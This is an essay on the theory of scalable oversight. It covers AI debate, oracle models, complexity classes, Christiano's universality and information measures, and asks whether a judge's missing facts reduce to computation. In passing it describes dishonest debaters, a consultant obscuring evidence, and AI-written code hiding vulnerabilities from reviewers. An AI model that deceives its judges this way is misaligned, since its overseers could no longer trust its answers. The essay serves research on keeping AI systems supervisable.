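# Can a judge's missing knowledge be treated as costly computation or experiment? Oversight models and access to the world

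## Judges, debates and oracles: the background

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research concerned with how a person or a weak machine can supervise a more capable AI system. The supervisor, usually called the judge, has to accept or reject answers that it could not have produced. For example, an AI system might name the two large primes whose product is a certain 600-digit number, or state the melting point of an alloy that a laboratory made last week. The judge could have found neither answer unaided, but the obstacles look quite different, since factoring the number takes a lot of computation and finding the melting point requires an experiment with a furnace.

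A computer can easily multiply two primes, but conventional computers have no known practical way to recover them from a product of about 617 digits, the size commonly used for encryption, as Business Standard's *Explained* notes. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored a 260-digit number. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), this took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) and cost about $414,000 by Lu's estimate. The work was all arithmetic on digits that anyone could read, and anyone can now check the result by multiplying the factors. Somebody could perhaps calculate the alloy's melting point from its recipe alone, but the ordinary way to find it is to heat a piece and watch.

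Should a mathematical model of oversight treat both cases as things the judge has not yet worked out, or does it need a separate way to represent facts the judge has never seen?

### Oversight and debate

The standard definitions leave this open. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two of them. Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making effective use of limited human oversight in training, which is a problem of scarce attention. Samuel Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 about supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", which is a problem of ability. Neither mentions facts that the system has and the supervisor lacks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks how to reward the right behaviour in a superhuman system when people cannot efficiently judge the behaviour,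 or even the system's justification for it. This work is all still research, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

Debate is the proposed solution with the most developed theory. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game between two AI debaters. Each states an answer to a question, and they then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. During training, debaters are rewarded for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which the paper presents as an empirical bet.

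"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for one destination over the other is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, including beaches, prices and February temperatures. The debate follows a single path down that tree, on the theory that two strong opponents will steer towards the point that decides the matter. A novice can likewise tell who won a game of Go between two masters without being able to evaluate a single move. The path in the holiday example ends on a fact about passport offices, which the judge either already knows or has to look up.

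Debate is naturally compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments showing that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. It attributes many of the errors with human consultants to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Results for machine judges are less consistent. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .068).

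### The judge as an algorithm

To prove results about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

In this setting, a "problem" is a set of yes/no questions, and an algorithm solves it by answering every one correctly. We can put factoring in this form by asking whether the number $N$ has a factor larger than 1 and no larger than $k$. About a thousand such questions, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by what it takes to solve or check them, and four classes matter here.

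- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve outright in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, or witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check; the factoring question is an example, since the factor itself is the witness and one division checks it.
- MA (for Merlin and Arthur, a powerful prover and a limited checker) is like NP, except that the checker may toss coins, and must accept some witness with probability above 2/3 when the answer is "yes" and every witness with probability below 1/3 when it is "no".
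- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

Nobody has published a polynomial-time method for factoring on a conventional computer. Rumours in November 2026 that an AI laboratory had one ended with a paper that did not concern RSA encryption, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

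Debate climbs through these classes as it gets longer. Write $H$ for the judge's algorithm and $q$ for the question. A judge working alone computes $H(q)$ and stays inside P. If one debater may hand over a witness $x$, the judge can settle every question of the form "is there an $x$ such that $H(q,x)$ accepts?", which is NP. Let an opponent reply with $y$, and the form becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

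so that Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. The proof takes only a couple of lines, because textbooks already characterise PSPACE by alternating formulas of exactly this kind.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can referee so much computation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to split her count into the primes below 500 and the primes from 500 upwards. Her two figures must add up to 170, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about ten halvings the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one primality test, instead of testing every number in the range.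 For numbers of $n$ binary digits, the debate takes about $n$ rounds, while a direct count would mean testing $2^n$ candidates. Bob needs his unlimited computing power to know which half contains the error.

Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy. They do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE, and people are not cleanly specified polynomial-time algorithms. They draw from the theorem the idea that the judge's weakness need not limit the debaters.

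### A judge short of time, and a judge short of facts

This judge's only weakness is a shortage of time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the theory of debate, describes the 2018 assumptions this way. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe that the scalable oversight literature in general assumes that the AI's advantage is "largely computational".

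In the 2018 model this is close to true by construction. The judge and the debaters start from the same question $q$, and given long enough, the judge could work out anything a debater works out from it. No quantity in the model measures what the judge knows. Somebody could write the melting points of a million alloys into $H$ by hand, but the theorem has no term for them, and the new alloy would not be on the list. That leaves two ways to pose the alloy question. One is to put enough physics and chemistry into $q$ for the answer to follow from it, so that the judge faces a long calculation, as with the 600-digit number. The other is to leave the physics out, in which case the debaters can assert any temperature and the judge cannot tell a true figure from a false one.

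Irving and colleagues recognized this limit of their model. When a question is too large to show to a person (their examples include a ten-gigapixel image of the sky), they let the debaters reveal small pieces of it, but note that this works only if the debaters cannot lie about what a piece contains. Debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads, for example, if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

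Their experiment was about facts and hardly about reasoning. In 2018 they had no debaters that could outthink a person on a wide range of subjects, so they proposed giving debaters information the judge could not see, as a substitute for better reasoning. Both debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit. The judge, a small neural network already trained to guess digits from a few pixels, saw nothing at first. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance, and they took turns uncovering pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

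These are large gains, but the rules prevented debaters from forging pixels, though they could still choose misleading ones. So the 2018 paper contains a theorem about a judge who lacks time and an experiment with a judge who lacks facts, with little more to connect them than the hope that one limitation can stand in for the other.

### Oracles

The usual way to bring facts into such a model is to add an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. Formally, an oracle is a function $\mathcal{O}$ that takes a string of some fixed length and returns 0 or 1. An oracle machine is an ordinary algorithm that can also write down a string $z$, called a query, and read $\mathcal{O}(z)$ in the next step. The machine has no access to the oracle's inner workings, and a query counts as one step whether the answer came from a lookup or from a year of laboratory work.

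Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, reformulated the theory of debate using oracle machines. Their oracle mainly represents human judgement, but it also covers search results, camera and sensor observations, and the outputs of other software. They also allow noisy oracles, which answer each query with an independent random bit. The classes above carry over to oracle machines. For example, a problem is in $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathcal{O}}$ if a polynomial-time machine with access to $\mathcal{O}$ can check a witness for every "yes" answer.

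Finding the alloy's melting point requires an environment oracle, which answers queries using a measurement, an experiment, a sensor or a record. One query might be "does the sample melt below 1,500 °C?", answered by heating the sample in a furnace. Ten such queries, each halving the interval, narrow a range of a thousand degrees to about one. An oracle that represented only human judgement would not help, because a person who has never heated the alloy can only guess. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* allows for this by letting the human oracle give a third reply, "I don't know", to queries that the debaters can answer.

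Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an oracle to define a trustworthy debate precisely. Debater $A$ argues for "yes" and debater $B$ argues for "no". The judge, which they call the verifier, reads the exchange, may query the oracle, and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject. Let $L$ be the set of questions whose true answer is "yes", and fix two thresholds with $1 \ge c > \tfrac12 > s \ge 0$.

- Completeness $c$: if the question is in $L$ and $A$ follows the honest strategy, the judge accepts with probability at least $c$, whatever $B$ does.
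- Soundness $s$: if the question is not in $L$ and $B$ follows the honest strategy, the judge accepts with probability at most $s$, whatever $A$ does.

"Whatever" is meant literally, and includes a dishonest debater with unlimited computing time. The exact thresholds matter less than the gap between them. If $c$ is 2/3 and $s$ is 1/3, taking the majority vote of 101 independent repetitions reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to below 1%. But "true" means true according to the oracle. If the thermometer in the furnace reads fifty degrees high, even a protocol with perfect completeness and soundness will always certify a melting point that is fifty degrees too high.

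The definition also separates three quantities that the 2018 model did not: the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time, and the number of queries the judge makes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use them to design debates in which honest debate is feasible for the debaters as well as the judge. Counting queries distinguishes missing facts from missing computation, since a judge can have plenty of time but no queries left. However, several well-known theorems about how much a single prover can demonstrate to a weak verifier fail once everyone has access to an oracle.

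Researchers disagree about whether oversight theory needs that separate account. On the reduction view, enough computation, search or experiment could in principle close every knowledge gap (a question the debaters can answer and the judge cannot), so the furnace is just another long task. A rival view is that some facts have to be observed and can't be reasoned out from what the judge already has. Others hold that an AI system can learn things from data without having any argument for them, which would leave the judge with nothing to check.

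## First position: missing knowledge is work the judge has not done

According to the reduction view, a judge could obtain any missing fact with enough computing time or laboratory time. The strongest form of the argument, set out below, combines points from several people.

1. Whatever an AI system knows, it got by computing on data.
2. Human judgement is a computation too.
3. Any reasonable kind of computer can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a person could in principle work through whatever the AI worked through.
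4. If nobody can calculate an answer, somebody can test it, and a test is one more step with a price.
5. Every knowledge gap is therefore a cost, and what the judge doesn't know is work the judge hasn't done.

Geoffrey Irving has similarly described scalable oversight as a way to speed up an intractable computation built from tractable parts, which can be people or ordinary software. On this view, the right computation already exists but takes too long. Irving was answering a critic who feared that debate would require people to answer questions unlike any they had considered before, and that they would answer badly. He suggested formalising part of the subject. People would check a specification where the questions are familiar, software would then rely on that specification, and the later stages of the computation would need fewer human answers.

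### Imitating the AI by hand

The claim that one computer can imitate another without a large slowdown is called the extended Church-Turing thesis. The original thesis is that a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape) can compute anything that a mechanical procedure can. The extended thesis is that, for any reasonable model of computation, there is a polynomial $p$ such that a Turing machine that may toss coins can imitate $T$ steps of that model in at most $p(T)$ steps. Nobody can prove this, because "reasonable" has no formal definition.

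Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving apply the thesis to oversight in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. They consider the complaint that some computations do not break down into human-judgeable steps, and reply that anyone who accepts the thesis must give up the strongest form of this complaint. The AI and the person are both computing, so the human-judgeable version can only be polynomially longer. They concede the weaker complaint that a polynomially longer version can still be impractically long. If the AI takes a million steps and the human-judgeable version takes the cube of that, the transcript has $10^{18}$ steps, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 32 years.

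The argument needs people to be able to carry out any program one step at a time, which they can do with enough pencils and paper. It isn't enough that human judgement is a computation, because a thermostat also computes something but can never factor a number. People's ability to carry out any program means that a transcript a human can judge always exists in a trivial sense, as the list of every multiplication inside the neural network. A judge who checked the whole list would know that the network outputs 1,412 °C when asked for the alloy's melting point, but she would still have no reason to think the alloy melts at that temperature.

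In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, draws a related distinction between two computations that reach the same beliefs, one by doing a lot of work and the other because someone guessed the result and wrote it in beforehand. An observer might reasonably trust the first but distrust the second.

The reduction view needs a transcript that gives the judge grounds for believing the answer, and the extended Church-Turing thesis does not supply one. Brown-Cohen and Irving in effect assume that one exists. When they extend their model to debaters who know more than the judge, they give the debaters their own oracle and suppose that a program using only human judgement can reproduce its answer to any query of length $n$ in $f(n)$ steps. They acknowledge that for some pairs of oracles, the debaters' is so much more powerful that human judgement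 alone can achieve nothing interesting. The formal model therefore assumes from the start that every gap in the judge's knowledge can be closed in a finite number of steps.

### Quantum computers and the thesis

The thesis may also be false as stated. Aharonov and Vazirani (2012), in *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?*, distinguish two readings of it. A Turing machine can stand for a mathematician doing a long calculation on paper, or for any computing device someone could physically build.

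In a world of classical physics, the two readings agree. Once we allow for noise and imperfect control, local differential equations behave like a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that each update by a fixed rule), which a Turing machine can simulate efficiently. A physicist who knew the theory could therefore efficiently calculate the outcome of any experiment. This would support the reduction view, since using the furnace would only be a convenient alternative to doing the calculation.

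In a quantum world the two readings differ. Describing a system of $n$ quantum spins takes $2^n$ complex numbers, which at $n = 500$ exceeds the estimated number of particles in the universe. The physicist working on paper still computes classically, and as far as anyone knows she would need exponential time to predict what some of these systems do quickly. An alloy is a quantum system with a huge number of particles, so although approximations often work well for real materials, the thesis no longer guarantees that somebody could calculate the melting point in a reasonable time.

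The evidence against the classical thesis is good but not conclusive. Aharonov and Vazirani point to early quantum algorithms with a provable exponential advantage, but those proofs concern black-box problems, in which the computer can only query an oracle. Peter Shor's later quantum algorithm factors numbers far faster than any known classical method, though nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, accordingly describes quantum computing as a challenge to the thesis.

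Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, argues that existing quantum computers have now outperformed classical ones. In the experiments he relies on, a quantum computer runs a random sequence of operations and returns strings of 0s and 1s, which should appear with particular probabilities. To his knowledge, classical computers have reproduced only the earliest of these experiments, Google's 53-qubit run from 2019. The task is nearly useless. Fewer than half of the other researchers in the field whom he informally polled believed that anyone had achieved a quantum advantage.

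The people running these experiments were in the judge's position. Their standard score averages the ideal probability of each string the machine returned, scaled so that a perfect machine gets about 1 and a machine that returns uniformly random strings gets 0. Classical computers cannot calculate those probabilities for the full-size circuits, so the experimenters scored smaller or more structured circuits and extrapolated. A team at the company Quantinuum also ran its circuits forwards and then backwards and measured how often the machine returned to its initial state. Hangleiter finds this evidence convincing and thinks it meets the standard of most physics experiments, but he still counts verifiability as an open loophole because a dishonest owner of a machine might be able to cheat undetected.

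The quantum objection does not directly weaken the imitation argument for AI systems that run on classical chips, since a Turing machine can imitate a classical chip. The objection matters when the AI can use a quantum computer, or when the question is about how a physical system behaves.

Aharonov and Vazirani also suggest repairing the argument by asking the judge only to check the computation, not to redo it. For example, a physicist cannot predict which factors a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm will return for a 600-digit number, but she can predict that they will multiply to give that number. She can therefore test quantum mechanics by multiplying the factors, without having predicted them.

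Interactive proofs extend this to answers that have no such convenient check. Suppose a powerful but untrusted prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same network under different labels. The chance of guessing right $k$ times in a row is $1/2^k$, so a false claim has about a one in a million chance of passing twenty rounds, even though the verifier never compares the networks.

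Aharonov and Vazirani propose treating the experimenter as the verifier and the quantum system as the prover. She runs a series of related experiments, chosen partly at random, and checks that the results are consistent with one another. If they are, she can accept the original result. Otherwise, she learns only that there is an error in how she prepared the system or in quantum mechanics itself.

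They did not know in 2012 whether a purely classical experimenter could check every quantum computation this way. Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban had shown that an experimenter who could store and manipulate three qubits could do so. In the simplest version of their method, she pairs each qubit with a check qubit in a known state and scrambles the pair with a random operation that she keeps secret. When the machine returns the pair, she unscrambles it and looks at the check qubit, which is likely to have changed from its known state if the machine has tampered with the pair.

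Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, showed that a classical polynomial-time verifier with no qubits can check any efficient quantum computation by exchanging messages with a single untrusted quantum computer. Her proof assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve "learning with errors", the problem of finding a hidden list of numbers from many linear equations that contain small random errors. *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) notes that the protocol takes four messages and that an efficient quantum cheater succeeds with negligible probability.

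The repaired premise is that a classical judge can efficiently check whatever an efficient quantum machine can compute, provided that learning with errors is hard. This guarantee is weaker than debate's in one respect, because debate was supposed to be sound even against opponents with unlimited computing time. Debate with unlimited debaters also covers quantum computation, because PSPACE contains everything a quantum computer can do in polynomial time, but the honest debater might then need to be far more powerful than a quantum computer. Aharonov and Vazirani raise the same difficulty about older interactive proofs for counting problems.

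I would not call this a small repair to the argument, but it does rescue the part that matters for oversight.

The judge ends up with good reason to accept an answer she could neither derive nor follow. But she has verified only a calculation of what quantum mechanics predicts for an alloy of a given description, which doesn't establish whether the lump in the furnace fits that description.

### The box that makes electricity for ever

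The argument relies on tests where calculation can't settle a question. In an online discussion of doubly-efficient debate, the commenter bhauth questioned whether a judge can always use them. In bhauth's example, an inventor shows your boss a large box that supposedly produces electricity endlessly. You object that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss does not know the concept or the reasoning behind it. The inventor plugs something in, the box delivers a little electricity, and your boss is impressed. If you suggest looking at other machines, the inventor points at the sun, which has produced energy for as long as anyone has watched it.

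Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the honest side could respond in several ways. It could at least argue that the demonstration is weak evidence, since a box that makes some electricity need not make an infinite amount. It could also break "perpetual motion machines are impossible" into smaller claims, and keep breaking those down until it reached a claim about how a particular experiment will turn out. The boss could then run the experiment and pick the winner.

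bhauth replied that no practical number of experiments gets you to such a general conclusion without abstractions like potential energy, entropy and Noether's theorem (which derives conservation laws from symmetries). Without them the boss would have to examine every type of machine separately, and the premise of the story is that he doesn't have them.

Shah answered by breaking the argument into four claims: energy can be neither created nor destroyed; electricity is a form of energy; the box has no infinite source of energy; and these together imply that the box cannot produce infinite electricity. The inventor has to dispute at least one. The debate then continues on one disputed claim alone, so the boss never has to understand the others. If the dispute is about conservation of energy, the next layer might be that people have tested the principle many times, that the confirming results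 outweigh the rest, and that scientists overwhelmingly accept it. Shah expected to reach something concrete fairly quickly. He admitted that he would find the debate harder to play out if the debaters could not appeal to scientific authority, because he did not know in enough detail why physicists believe the principle.

Shah has a good point about the inference. A judge can check it with the word "energy" left blank: if nobody can create X, electricity is a form of X, and the box has no infinite source of X, then the box cannot supply infinite electricity. The other claims are harder to check this way, because somebody has to connect X to things the boss can measure. bhauth objected that Shah's statement of the conservation claim was not strictly correct, because of $E = mc^2$. The usual remedy is to count mass as a form of energy, but then a dispute can start over what counts as energy,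 and the boss is badly placed to settle it. The claim that "people have tested the principle many times" is about laboratory records. The boss needs to consult those records or repeat some of the tests, and he cannot do either just by thinking for longer.

### The best answer the AI has

Shah also narrowed the goal of debate to producing the best answer given what the AI knows, which may not be the true answer. The two debaters are copies of the same AI with the same information, so if the inventor is running a trick, the other debater should know the trick and can explain it. If the inventor sincerely believes in the box, Shah considers the case out of scope.

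Suppose both debaters learned the alloy's melting point from a handbook with a misprint, which gives 1,450 °C instead of the correct 1,400 °C. A debate that ends with the judge accepting 1,450 °C has succeeded by Shah's standard. This makes the reduction view easier to defend, because the judge only has to recover what the AI already got from data and computation. But the standard is hard to reconcile with letting the boss run experiments. If the judge melts the alloy herself, she gets 1,400 °C, which neither debater believed. A protocol designed only to recover the AI's best answer has no obvious way to use an experiment that refutes both sides.

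### Universality

bhauth then pressed the harder case. Suppose the boss asks "What is energy?" and nobody can explain it to him. Shah replied that he generally thinks of debate that scales without limit as resting on a universality assumption, which rules out concepts that the judge can never understand. He added that he would not be very troubled if the assumption turned out to be false. He did not expect a gap so large that the judge could not grasp the debaters' concepts given arbitrary amounts of time and explanation, and he would want to keep the gap small by building up through a series of overseers, each only slightly weaker than the system it judges.

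bhauth found this implausible, since people already fail to get concepts across to one another. Shah answered that human arguments are far shorter than the ones he had in mind, and that they usually aim to make both sides understand, which debate does not require. Another participant proposed making the series of overseers by adding controlled amounts of noise to a strong model, to weaken it by small degrees. bhauth doubted that this would help, because a model's abilities might jump at certain points even if the noise changed smoothly.

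Christiano's work on universality gives the assumption a more exact form. He asks whether there are kinds of reasoning that work but that people fundamentally cannot understand. Let $C$ be the computation under supervision, and let $A[C]$ be the overseer matched to it, such as a debate of suitable length. Write $\mathbb{E}^1$ for the overseer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^2$ for those that an onlooker could reasonably ascribe to $C$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the onlooker's own. The overseer dominates $C$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple property $\Phi$ of the two sets of beliefs,

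$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big].$$

If the onlooker hears that the overseer estimates 1,400 °C and the AI estimates 1,450 °C, he expects the temperature to be about 1,400 °C, because he thinks the overseer has already accounted for anything useful in the AI's figure. A family of overseers is universal if $A[C]$ dominates $C$ for every computation $C$.

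One of Christiano's examples shows how an overseer might come to know what a program has learned from data. The program searches for rules that predict past observations and selects a set that includes "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Overseers need access to the same observations to work out that these rules make the data likely. They can then infer by Bayes' theorem that the rules are probably true, and follow the program's deductions from them.

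Christiano's definition is also stricter about facts than Shah's informal version. If the onlooker knows a fact, a universal overseer must know it too. Christiano says that a debate judged by Alice cannot be universal from his own point of view unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Unlimited time would not let Alice meet this condition if she lacks a measurement. Christiano calls the definition preliminary and thinks none of the practical schemes he lists is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

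### A cost with no ceiling

Shah allows the judge arbitrary amounts of time, whereas Christiano is mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than the computation they oversee. The claim that "every gap is a cost" is much less useful under Shah's assumption, because it rules out very little when time is unlimited. For example, a judge with exponential time can factor the 600-digit number by trying every candidate, which nobody would call oversight.

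Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, defends a version of this position that includes a budget in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He thinks scalable oversight is mainly for AI systems that take many actions, each of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it. A reviewer might be able to establish whether one AI-written code change contains a hidden vulnerability, but checking every change this way would cost more than anyone would pay. Better oversight techniques lower the cost of checking each action. Shlegeris accepts that this framing fails for sufficiently subtle actions. If checking one action would cost more than the AI project's whole budget, being unable to afford the check is no different from being unable to do it.

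Within such a budget, the reduction view is falsifiable, and it seems to describe much ordinary supervision well. Irving has considered what to do when the budget runs out. He imagines that people have a theory A, which works within limits, while AI systems have found a better theory B that people cannot reach even with the best oversight techniques available. He hopes that debate could still establish where theory A stops being reliable, much as physicists knew the energies and distances at which they had tested Newtonian mechanics. The judge would then decline the questions that need theory B. Irving accepts that this fails if people need theory B to succeed, for example because they are competing with someone who has it.

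The extended Church-Turing thesis doesn't bound how long an experiment takes. It relates the running time of one computer to that of another, but a measurement takes as long as the process being measured. Observing whether a coating lasts thirty years takes thirty years, and your boss could watch the box for the rest of his life without learning whether it runs forever.

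## Second position: some facts have to be observed

Suppose someone tosses a coin in a locked room, writes down the result and leaves. A judge outside the room will guess the result correctly half the time, however long she thinks. On the reduction view, opening the door is just another step that uses resources. The second position is that opening the door differs in kind from a calculation, because it gives the judge information that was not in the material she already had. Two short proofs support this claim, but both depend on assumptions that a defender of the reduction view can question.

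### An unseen bit

Let $b$ be the result of the toss, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Let $X$ be everything the judge has, including the question, her data and any coins she tosses herself, and suppose that $X$ is independent of $b$. Whatever algorithm she runs, its answer is some function $g(X)$ with value 0 or 1. Then

$$\Pr[g(X)=b]=\tfrac12\Pr[g(X)=0]+\tfrac12\Pr[g(X)=1]=\tfrac12.$$

This calculation does not depend on the running time of $g$. Her chance of guessing all $m$ independent tosses is $2^{-m}$, or about one in a million for twenty tosses.

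The proof requires $X$ to be independent of $b$. If the judge had a film of the coin leaving the thrower's hand, that would no longer be true, and a long enough calculation might recover the result from the coin's speed and spin. So the argument applies only to facts that have left no trace in what the judge has, and a defender of the reduction view can reply that most facts leave traces somewhere.

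### A record that no short program prints

The other proof uses Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a programming language, and let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string $x$. A million zeros have a very small $K$, because a short loop prints them. For any computable function $f$,

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x)+K(f)+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the language. To see why, take the shortest program for $x$ and the shortest program for $f$, and add a fixed instruction to run the second on the output of the first. Together they print $f(x)$, so the shortest program for $f(x)$ can't be any longer.

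Suppose a laboratory records 1,000 coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard counting argument. There are $2^{1000}$ possible records but at most $2^{980}$ programs of 980 bits or fewer, so such programs can produce fewer than one in a million of the records. If the judge's notes amount to 300 bits and her method of calculation to 200, she can derive only strings with a complexity of about 500 bits or less, so she almost certainly cannot derive the laboratory's record.

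However, nobody can prove that a particular record has no short program. Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent formal system has a limit $L$ and cannot prove that any given string has complexity above $L$. Finzi and colleagues say that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits. A defender of the reduction view can therefore always maintain that this record has a short program nobody has found, although the odds against it are a million to one.

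A more practical difficulty is that real judges have libraries. If the judge owns a terabyte of text, $K(x)$ is far above 1,000 and the inequality rules nothing out. What matters then is how much the library has to do with the record. In *Forbidden Information*, Leonid Levin measures this by

$$I(a:b)=K(a)+K(b)-K(a,b),$$

which is the number of bits saved by describing $a$ and $b$ together instead of separately. His conservation inequalities, which he published in 1974 and 1984, imply that $I(A(a):b)$ exceeds $I(a:b)$ by at most a constant for any computable transformation $A$. Adding random bits doesn't help much either, since the chance of gaining $k$ bits about $b$ that way is at most about $2^{-k}$. The exact definition matters here. With Kolmogorov's original 1965 formula, $K(a)-K(a|b)$, the inequality can fail even when $A$ just cuts $a$ in half.

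So if a library contains no information about the coin record, it will contain almost none after any amount of processing. By contrast, a short program can find the factors of a 600-digit number by trying every candidate, so in Levin's sense the judge has all the information about the factors as soon as she has the number.

### Long to describe, or long to compute

Trying every candidate up to 300 digits would take far longer than the age of the universe, and $K$ ignores this completely. Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988) measures the missing part. In a common formulation, the depth of $x$ is the shortest running time of any program that prints $x$ and is at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest one:

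$$D_s(x)=\min\{\text{time}(p): p \text{ prints } x,\ |p|\le K(x)+s\}.$$

The allowance $s$ stops the answer from depending on whether the very shortest program happens to be slow.

The record of 1,000 coin tosses has a long description but is shallow, because its shortest program is little more than a command to print the record, which runs quickly. A table of perfect play for every chess position has a short description but is deep. A page or two of code could produce it from the rules by exhaustive search, but as far as anyone knows, the search would take an impractically long time and no comparably short program would be quick.

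The reduction view is right about the chess table, since a judge who knows the rules lacks only time. For the coin record, she needs about 1,000 bits from outside and almost no time. Many scientific questions require both outside information and time. Specifying an alloy's melting point to the nearest degree in a thousand-degree range takes only about ten bits, but calculating it takes an accurate recipe and a great deal of physics.

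### What a judge can gain by computing

Both proofs apply to observers with unlimited time, and judges don't have unlimited time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure for observers who can use only a restricted set $\mathcal V$ of prediction methods. Let $h_X$ be the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs) that any method in $\mathcal V$ achieves when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and let $h_0$ be the lowest that any of them achieves with no input. The usable information $U$ that $X$ carries about $Y$ is the improvement:

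$$U=h_0-h_X.$$

Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack or not tomorrow, and an intercepted, encrypted message reveals which. The observer can read English but can't break codes, so the message gives her no usable information until someone decrypts it for her, when it gives her a full bit. In Claude Shannon's older theory, which assumes unlimited computing power, the encrypted message already contains that bit.

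Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information, and as invalidating the data processing inequality, the rule that processing data can't add Shannon information about anything else. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure but concludes, more carefully, that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. This description seems better, because the inequality remains true for Shannon information. Xu and colleagues also prove that if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the usable information is zero. Any function of $X$ is then also independent of $Y$, so no processing of $X$ can make it positive, and the argument about the unseen coin still holds.

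Finzi and colleagues consider all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that an observer with time $T$ can extract. The remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, which looks random to the observer.

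On this measure, computation alone can produce a lot of structure. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules with no human games. The rules and training procedure are short, so AlphaZero's Kolmogorov complexity is low, yet the trained network contains megabytes of strategy. They also ran cellular automata on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates. The models soon predicted perfectly under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 they kept improving, and the measured epiplexity was high.

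In a further experiment with rule 54, models without enough computing power to calculate every update learned increasingly elaborate regularities instead. Above a certain level of computing power, a model that calculated the updates one by one performed best, and the epiplexity dropped sharply.

This means that a judge can learn something by computing even though the Kolmogorov complexity cannot grow. For example, a judge who knows the rules of chess can learn a lot by having a machine play itself. But computing does not help the judge with the coin record. Finzi and colleagues show that $n$ uniformly random bits have almost no epiplexity and at least $n$ bits of time-bounded entropy, however large the time bound $T$ is.

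Their results on pseudorandom generators show that the boundary can be hard to see in practice. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. With a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, while its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. A judge given only the output could not tell whether she was missing a calculation or a million separate facts, though she could quickly compute the whole string if she had the seed and the generator.

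### Why simulation needs measurements

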